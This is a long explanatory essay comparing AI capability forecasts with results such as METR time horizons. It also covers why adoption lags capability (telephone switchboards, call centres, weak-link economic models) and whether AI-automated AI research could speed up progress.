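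On MMLU, an exam covering subjects from chemistry to law, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They were too optimistic about one benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures. This suggests they weren't simply cautious about everything. They underestimated how much reasoning would improve with larger language models and better methods of answering.

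AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. In a 2022 survey, their combined estimate gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A similar survey a year later gave 2047. Nobody knows the right date yet, so this 13-year shift doesn't show that the first forecast was wrong. But if forecasts are unbiased, researchers shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. A long run of revisions in one direction would be a sign that they react too slowly to new results.

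On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had taken part in the 2021 debate about takeoff, forecast how AI would perform on METR's software tasks by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because recent progress looked faster. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. That range is about as wide as the one-year error in the earlier example of a measure that doubles annually.

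In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from five hours two and a half months earlier. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. METR's staff had also been cautious. In an informal poll, ten of them put the chance that the best horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026 at 29% on average, assuming METR still reported one.

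According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, these models are at the upper edge of the range Cotra forecast in January, with a month of the year left.

A simple extrapolation could have come closer. Opus 4.5 was released in late November 2025, and METR's revised figure for it was 5 hours 20 minutes. Twelve months of growth at the old seven-month doubling time would bring this to about 17 hours, while the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January gives about 37. The agreement with 40 is partly luck, since METR changed its tasks in between and "about a working week" is imprecise. Still, the recent rate predicted 2026 much better than the average since 2019.

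### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August, so it had risen only about half as much as predicted.

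Another commenter pointed to the scenario's chart of time horizons, on which the 80% horizon reached four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The longest 50% horizon METR had measured by the end of the year was about five hours. If that model's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's was, the scenario's figure was roughly four times too high.

In the same month, ryan_greenblatt reviewed arguments for very fast AI progress in 2025 that had seemed fairly convincing at the time. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, and this might have raised the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. The year had brought no very large jumps, though progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical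 rate.

Cotra's corrected forecast may also prove too high. After the surprise in February, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anybody could measure it. By late November the horizon was apparently less than half that. The year isn't over, and METR's update may not cover the newest models, but going from 40 to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the latest rate.

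The table compares these forecasts with the results.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| AI 2027, SWE-bench, August 2025 | 85% | 75% |
| Fast scenario that ryan_greenblatt had taken seriously, August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Cotra in January, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |
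| Cotra in March, end of 2026 | over 100 hours | about 40 hours by November |

Forecasts have missed in both directions. Those that were too low mostly came from people who continued a long-run trend or made a modest allowance for faster progress, as with the Olympiad medal that both Christiano and Yudkowsky had thought unlikely. Those that were too high came from people who expected the rate itself to rise steeply within months. The sample is small and rather haphazard, and people are more likely to write about a forecast after a surprise. This evidence supports using the recent rate with wide margins of error on both sides, but not adding a fixed upward correction for pessimism.

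AI 2027 may even have predicted progress that was too fast on one measure and too slow on another, so its dozen dated predictions have to be judged separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that AI is speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The argument rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns one company.

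### The plateau that has not come

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and placed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. A standard logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it can at most double after that. The longest horizon METR had measured around then was under two hours, for Grok 4, which would put the ceiling below four hours.

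Later results are hard to reconcile with that curve. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a very wide margin of error, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above four hours. The working-week figure is more than four doublings above Grok 4's, though it comes from a different set of tasks. Individual models can land above a fitted curve, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain that way.

METR had not fitted an S-curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. In March 2025 it found that the exponential fitted far better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it becomes infinite on a particular date. Doubling times have since shortened, so the comparison with curves like the hyperbola would be worth repeating.

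This fit failed, but that doesn't refute Ge and colleagues' more general argument that growth depends on new technologies arriving as older ones level off. Training models to reason at length was one such technology in 2024 and 2025, and growth could slow once it is exhausted and nothing replaces it. The results since February show that this slowdown had not happened by November 2026, but they provide little evidence about 2028.

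### When the tasks run out

Since 8 May 2026, METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The test had few long tasks even after METR expanded it in January, and METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind the original measure took its contractors eight hours or less.

When an agent succeeds on nearly every task up to eight hours long and on most of the few longer ones, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond almost all of the data, so its horizon is an extrapolation from the fitted curve. This happened with Opus 4.6. The test contained 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. One or two different results among those 19 would have changed the estimate considerably.

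The November update eased this problem by adding longer tasks, but it introduced a new weakness. Hardly anyone can pay several experts to spend weeks on each of many tasks, and Faisal reports that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. How much this distorts the trend depends on the kind of error. If every estimate is double the true time, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. But suppose the estimates are right for five-hour tasks and double the true time for tasks estimated at 40 hours. The apparent rise from five hours to 40 is then really a rise from five to 20, which is two doublings instead of three. If it took 10.8 months, the doubling time would be 5.4 months, not 3.6.

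In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors could affect results from METR's earlier data. METR treats each human completion time as exact, ignores failed human attempts and uses rough estimates for tasks nobody completed. Allowing for these uncertainties changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

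This supports forecasts of growth but weakens forecasts of when a model will reach a particular length of task. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by almost five months. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, an error the public data can't rule out. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

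Task length may also become a less meaningful measure as tasks get longer. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that an hour of debugging is hard to split among people, but a team can divide most projects that take months. METR excludes collections of separate problems, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. But if a year-long software project is mostly a set of week-long jobs, then once agents can reliably do those jobs, they might soon manage the whole project, with other agents to plan and keep records. The time horizon would then rise sharply with little change in what any single agent can do.

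Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team rather than one person. The two times have been nearly the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours. For longer tasks they could diverge quickly, and a forecaster would have to choose which one to extrapolate.

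### Judgement and real work

Both trend lines depend mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Companies can also train models most easily on these tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a score. Tests can show immediately whether code works as specified, but it takes months to judge whether a research direction was well chosen. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on tasks that are harder to score.

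METR included a few such tasks in its November update. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Two verbal grades a year apart are too little data to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

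METR's earlier studies are partly reassuring. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, though from very different starting levels. But it also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) measures the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, Naam finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart and Epoch AI's index are about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). AI 2027's figures are more than 110 times as long as Naam's for both companies.

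Some of the gap could come from requests that no one could fulfil. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible, an agent with GPT-5's curve would have to succeed on 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to 11. Its 50% horizon would fall proportionally less, from 137 minutes to 104. Naam lists impossible tasks among the criticisms of the post. They might explain a factor of two or three, but even if they made up a tenth of all tasks, they would leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

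A constant gap would delay the trend but not slow it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half to two years at recent rates. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts imply. A widening gap would be a serious problem for any forecast of useful work based on either measure.

OpenAI's figures near 50% success look different. The company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If success in real work falls with task length as steeply as on GPT-5's curve, that rise corresponds to a horizon doubling time of a little under four months, almost the same as on METR's tests. The assumption about steepness is uncertain, and staff may have become better at choosing and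 explaining tasks. But both results could be true if agents are quickly learning to do more kinds of work some of the time and only slowly becoming dependable at any of them.

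## Why adoption lags behind capability

Employers can take decades to adopt a machine that already does its job well, so people who follow jobs and products can see slow change long after engineers have solved the technical problem. The telephone switchboard is a well-documented case.

### Ninety years to replace telephone operators

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network, didn't put its first dial telephones into service until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why automation took so long.

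For the first thirty years, automatic telephone switches weren't good enough. AT&T tested them in the early 1900s and found them no better than operators and hardly any cheaper. By 1917 they could match operators for speed and accuracy, and the company's engineers expected them to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%. AT&T made its own equipment, had plenty of capital, and was struggling to hire enough young women for the switchboards. Yet dial service had reached only 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The Depression and the Second World War slowed adoption, but they were too short to explain a sixty-year delay.

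One obstacle to replacing telephone operators was that the rest of AT&T's business depended on them. Operators timed calls and wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. Callers asked for exchanges by name, and they couldn't dial those names until AT&T put letters next to the digits. The company also had to issue new telephones and directories, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

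Suppose a switching machine saves a telephone company ten cents a call but adds fifteen cents a call in billing work, because operators no longer write tickets for the billing office. Buying the machine would lose the company five cents a call. If somebody then invents an automatic billing meter, the machine becomes worth buying even though it hasn't improved. A forecaster who tracked only the quality of switching machines couldn't predict when this would happen.

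The other obstacle was town size. Machines saved the most in big cities, where operators' work was far more complicated because a network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. That is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and just over a billion for 45,000. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. The island that converted last had about 2,000 people.

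AT&T automated slowly even though its regulators' rules rewarded spending on equipment. It was a regulated monopoly, so its delay may not be typical of other companies, but Feigenbaum and Gross found similar delays in countries with state-run telephone services. Britain's automation lasted from 1912 to 1976, and Australia's from 1912 to 1991.

Most of the towns that converted did so all at once, and conversion removed nearly half of the local operators' jobs. The national curve rose over six decades because towns converted at different times. A subscriber on the Californian island saw no change for nearly sixty years after Norfolk converted, until the island's whole system changed at midnight on 4 June 1978. Neither the national average nor one town's experience would have predicted the other well.

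Even the loss of so many jobs was hard to see in broader statistics. *Answering the Call of Automation* compares cities that converted at different times and finds that young women who reached working age after their city converted were no less likely to have a job. Growth in clerical and service work made up for the lost operator jobs.

### Automation in 832 kinds of job

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), Scholl and Hanson looked for signs of a new wave of automation across the US labour market. They used 1,505 expert reports on the level of automation in 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019, along with descriptions of those jobs from O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

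Pay, employment and two published measures of how vulnerable each job was to automation together accounted for about 15% of the variance in ratings between jobs. Twenty-five ordinary features of the jobs accounted for about 55%. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work.

The best model for predicting which jobs were automated did not change over the twenty years. Its features also did not become less predictive, as they should have if software had started to automate a new kind of work, such as translation or legal research. Jobs that became more automated showed no systematic change in pay or employment. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) similarly finds that a job's degree of automation was only weakly related to its later growth between 2005 and 2015. Most of the change in people's work happened within occupations,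 so counts of job titles would miss it.

The average rating didn't rise either, but this result is less secure. In Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, Hanson says that the experts' standards may have drifted, so automation could have increased greatly without affecting the ratings. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 because it used spreadsheets would have seemed ordinary in 2019. The data are also thin, with fewer than two reports per job, so the study could easily miss a change that affected only a few occupations.

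The study provides little evidence about how fast AI's capabilities will improve. Its twenty years include AlexNet's success with images in 2012 and BERT's jump in search scores in January 2019, but neither visibly affected the job ratings. The study is better evidence about adoption, since it shows that much-discussed advances in AI had not changed the general pattern of automation by 2019. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that five more years of data made little difference. Those years would end around 2024, before most of the progress in agents.

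### When one of two tasks becomes a hundred times faster

Telephone companies couldn't get the full benefit of automatic switching until they had changed billing, numbering and much else. Economists have a general model of this problem. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest ones limit the total. They call such tasks weak links. For a list of separate tasks, their formula is:

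Y = [Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and αᵢ is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an unlimited amount of one task leaves total output finite.

Suppose an insurer settles claims by reading paperwork and inspecting damage, with the two tasks weighted equally and output starting at 1. AI then makes the reading a hundred times faster but doesn't change the speed of inspections.

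| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output when reading is 100 times faster | Output when reading is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| Either task can fully replace the other | 50.5 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in half the work raises output to just under double. A customer waiting for a claim to be processed would notice a moderate improvement, even though a test of reading speed would show a much larger one.

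When σ is 0.5, the insurer's output rises to 3.3 if about four fifths of its readers retrain as inspectors. Some of the benefit therefore depends on how quickly people can change jobs, which a test of the AI doesn't measure.

Much depends on whether σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from other research and add some evidence of their own. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. That share should have grown if computing could easily replace other inputs. The decline supports a σ below 1 for computers as businesses have used them so far, but AI that can do nearly any office task might replace other inputs more easily.

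They also estimate how much total output would rise if AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and with σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise total output by only about 2%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 50%. With σ at 0.3, the gain from cognitive work would be just under 20%.

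### Seventy years of automation and the next thirty-five

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. They look at total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment can't explain. In US private business, it grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They then ask how fast it would have grown if no more tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, while existing machines kept improving.

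In the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, all of the growth disappears. Machines would have become so productive at their old tasks that businesses would have spent hardly anything on them, and further improvements would barely have mattered. In a revision dated 29 March, Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3 and estimated that 87% of the growth would disappear.

Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year in the March estimates. A machine that costs the same as a clerk today and improves 3% a year faster would be about 1.8 times as good value as the clerk after twenty years. Automation can therefore show up in productivity statistics long after it happens.

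These estimates rest on weak data. Nobody has a historical record of which tasks machines did, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate the share of tasks that were automated. It estimated that the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They called this the weak link in the January results. If tasks passed to machines at half that rate, the January estimate of the share of growth lost would fall from 100% to 45%. Automation would still be important, but much less dominant.

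In the projections, automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which leads to more automation. The table compares the projected income per person with a trend of constant growth.

| Version and scenario | 2040 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| January, history continues | 4% above trend | 19% above trend |
| January, research also becomes 25% more productive | 22% above trend | 73% above trend |
| March, history continues | 3% above trend | 13% above trend |
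| March, all machines improve as fast as computers have | 2.4 times trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

No real economy can have infinite income, so the last entry only means that the model stops working. The spread among the other forecasts is more informative. The slow ones assume that AI will continue the pace of automation since 1950, and the fast one assumes that the whole economy will behave like the computer industry. The researchers choose the pace, and the model calculates its consequences. The slow projections therefore don't refute someone who expects AI to do nearly all office work by 2030, because that person disagrees with the inputs.

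Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that economists and AI optimists differ largely over how seriously weak links constrain growth. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

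As in the earlier example of a job that AI takes over bit by bit, the largest gains come last. If machines could do 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts, output would rise 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if it were 0.3. Automating the remaining 5% would remove the limit on output.

Harmful uses of AI need not lag in the same way. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that breaking one link in a chain can be very costly. A criminal who uses AI to attack the financial system doesn't have to wait for banks to reorganise around the technology.

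### Tools and whole workers

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow effects, but they start from how technologies spread. In slides on AI as a normal technology, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters follow, such as individuals who use AI to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt what they do to the technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor give these steps different timescales and expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

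AT&T's history fits this account well. The company had a working product by about 1919. After that, most of the delay came from having to adapt the business and from small towns where the machines weren't yet worth their cost.

A common reply is that slow adoption is typical of tools, while a system that could replace a whole worker might spread much faster. A tool takes over one part of a job, so the company has to rearrange the rest of the job around it. A system that could do everything an employee does would require much less rearranging, since it could read the same email, fill in the same forms and ask a manager when something was unclear. For example, AT&T would not have needed new telephones, new directories or lessons in dialling if it had had a robot that could sit at a switchboard, write billing tickets and talk to callers.

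Feigenbaum and Gross offer some support for this reasoning. They contrast switching with hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions, and with antibiotics. Farmers and doctors could use these without changing much else. Software has a further advantage over both people and switching machines. Once a company has taught one agent its procedures, it can run a thousand copies, whereas it has to train each new employee separately.

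The reply is weak because it depends on a capability that current systems mostly lack. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. In Sierra's test of building customer service agents, AI did badly at finding out what the client wanted, which a new employee has to do all the time. While AI lacks this capability, companies have to prepare the work for it, and the slow stages still apply. If AI gains it, the history of tools will be a poor guide to how fast companies adopt AI.

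### Call centres

Customer service is a good place to look for early effects because AI agents' test scores have risen so much there. The evidence so far shows a much smaller change than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, recalls him saying that customer support would be "totally gone".

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied support staff who had an AI assistant. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the assistant raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15% (Fortune gives 14%), and that less experienced workers gained the most. A call centre with such a tool could handle the same number of issues with about 13% fewer hours of work, or keep all its staff if lower costs brought in 15% more work. The effect on jobs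 therefore depends on demand as well as productivity.

The number of call center jobs worldwide has begun to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the workforce data company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, and the latest of those falls was the steepest.

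The timing alone would be weak evidence that AI is responsible, but Revelio Labs also compares call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. The two moved together until ChatGPT launched. Since then, call centres have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. A general economic slowdown would probably have affected both, so AI is a plausible cause, though changes specific to call centres could have had the same effect.

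The trend is the opposite in the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced support. Contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing nearly 4% to 1.68 million, according to industry association figures reported in The Straits Times. Both sets of figures can be right, because the Philippine figures cover only one country, include a wider range of work than the global figures, and stop at the end of 2025. If a company closes a call centre with 1,000 staff in Ohio and opens one with 900 in Manila, the world total falls while the Philippine total rises. Revelio Labs did find that the decline began in high-income countries.

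AI may even have encouraged such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. An earlier AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports on the site by 17.5%.

National employment totals don't show how much of a rise or fall is due to AI. Philippine employment might have grown faster without AI. Jamaica's outsourcing jobs fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. In *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), the industry association's president attributes the loss to low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers.

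AI's effects may appear in hiring before total employment. The Straits Times describes a Stanford study of US payroll data up to June 2026, in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI than in others, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The researchers call this an early description and don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. If they are right about hiring, counting only layoffs would miss most of the change.

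### Why some companies hired people back

*Where will call center workers go* mentions several well-known companies that let their call center staff go and soon rehired them, even though a call costs, by the essay's estimate, $2 to $10 with a person and a few cents with an AI agent. The essay attributes the rehiring to technology that isn't good enough yet and customers' strong preference for people.

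Suppose a person costs a company $5 a call and an agent costs 10 cents, but the agent makes mistakes that a person would have avoided. If each mistake costs the company $100 in refunds and lost customers, the agent's total cost depends mostly on how often it makes one.

| Share of calls with an extra mistake | Average cost per call with the agent | Saving compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.10 | −$5.10 |
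| 5% | $5.10 | −$0.10 |
| 4% | $4.10 | $0.90 |
| 1% | $1.10 | $3.90 |

Raising the share of calls without such a mistake from 90% to 95% is a large improvement on a test, but this company shouldn't switch until the share reaches 96%. This is another threshold effect, and a company that overestimates the share by a few points will replace its staff too early and have to hire them back.

Adoption across a whole industry would probably be smoother. A mistake about a pizza order costs much less than one about a mortgage, so companies would reach the threshold at different times, as towns did with automatic switching. If an agent could tell which calls it was likely to get wrong, passed the hardest tenth to a person and handled the rest correctly, the average call would cost about 60 cents, a saving of nearly 90%.

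### Much more code, slightly more software

There is a similar gap in programming, where AI is already heavily used. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Somebody has to decide what the software should do, review the code, test it and fix what breaks, and AI may have sped up these steps much less.

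The weak-link formula can reproduce numbers like these. Making coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) while nothing else changes would raise releases by 30% if coding had a weight of about 36% in producing a release and σ were 0.5, or a weight of about 50% and σ were 0.3. Both weights are believable for a software company, although 180% was the top of the range, so the typical gap between the increases in coding and releases was probably smaller.

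Other explanations are possible. When code takes less effort to write, programmers may write more experiments they never mean to release, or split their work into smaller pieces, which raises the activity count. Downloads didn't rise to match the extra coding either, so the number of new programs people installed would have been a poor measure of how much faster programmers were writing code.

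## Whether AI that speeds up AI research breaks the trend

Writing code faster at an ordinary software company may eventually give customers better software, but at an AI company it may also produce a better model, which helps the programmers write the next round of code faster still. The older customer service programs had no such effect, since a phone menu that sorted callers well didn't help anybody design the next menu. Search engines had a mild version of this feedback, because good results attracted users whose clicks improved the results, but people still did all the research on ranking.

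Anyone who extends a trend assumes that the research behind it will keep growing at about the same rate. If AI does the research, better AI means more research, so that rate may change. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on whether the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a case in which AI could do all AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed. Only software could then improve, which here means network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would find more improvements.

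The simplest example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before.

If the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an endless series of them would fit into eight months. No real software can improve without limit on fixed hardware, so the model must fail before then. Improvements get harder to find in both versions. Because the number of researchers doubles each time, progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two.

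Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many AI researchers do the work, so:

time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

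| r | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | 106 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 |

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In the top row, software improves 32-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare, very roughly, with the yearly pace of all AI progress in early 2025, including hardware. An r above 1 doesn't require a discontinuity, because the steps in the bottom row are ordinary improvements of equal size that come at shorter and shorter intervals.

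### Estimating r before AI does the research

Research done by people gives some idea of r. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated that r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. An r of 1.4 implies that cumulative research doubled about every 13 months. Epoch AI's central estimates for other areas of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing programs use data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

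Eth and Davidson think these figures are too low for language models, because better training methods multiply the benefit of better prompts and tools, and because efficiency measures miss abilities that no earlier model had. They suggest that accounting for each might as much as double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. This adjustment is mostly judgement, but it matters a great deal because the vision estimate alone can't rule out an r below 1.

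The estimates of r already account for the common objection that ideas get harder to find, but only at the rate seen in the past, and the difficulty could grow faster. On fixed hardware, r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a best possible program. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit is just above human ability. By their rough figures, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations before adulthood, while developers were using close to 10²⁶ to train the largest models in early 2025. If a brain can learn with a hundredth of the computation, training methods probably have a lot of room to improve.

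### Experiments need computing power

A stronger objection is that those estimates come from years when researchers had more computing power every year to test their ideas, so some of the progress credited to their work may have come from hardware. Each increase in computing power also let them look for easy improvements that nobody had been able to try before. If an AI copied itself a million times, it wouldn't have a million times as many chips for experiments.

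If research output is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of computing power for experiments, ten times as much labour with the same chips produces only about 3.2 times as much research. In the feedback model, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise output by a factor of about 1.4, so r would have to be above 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. Computing power would limit progress even more if no amount of thinking could replace experiments.

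Researchers could get around some of the limits of fixed hardware. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, and a team can often predict the result of a large training run from small ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. AI researchers with plenty of time could also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. But small experiments help less if the improvements that matter appear only in large models. Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last if r were 0.5, and about 30% less time if r were 2.

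Training also takes time, often months for a leading model. If every generation took two months to train, a company could train only six a year, however capable its AI researchers were. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into eight months, or into 20 months if each took nine tenths as long. But shortening runs would leave less of each efficiency gain for improving the models, which would delay the acceleration and might prevent it.

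Eth and Davidson give a 30% to 60% chance that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware once AI could do all AI research. Companies would probably keep buying chips, which raises the chance, but AI cannot yet do all the research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covered only one invention, but it is the kind of work AI would need to do for the feedback model to apply.

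### Twice as fast at Anthropic

AI that only assists people can still speed up research. In autumn 2026, METR published the most detailed attempt so far to measure that speedup inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training computation, hiring and AI use. They took no payment. Anthropic gave them test scores for its unreleased models, but they did not test those models themselves.

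METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

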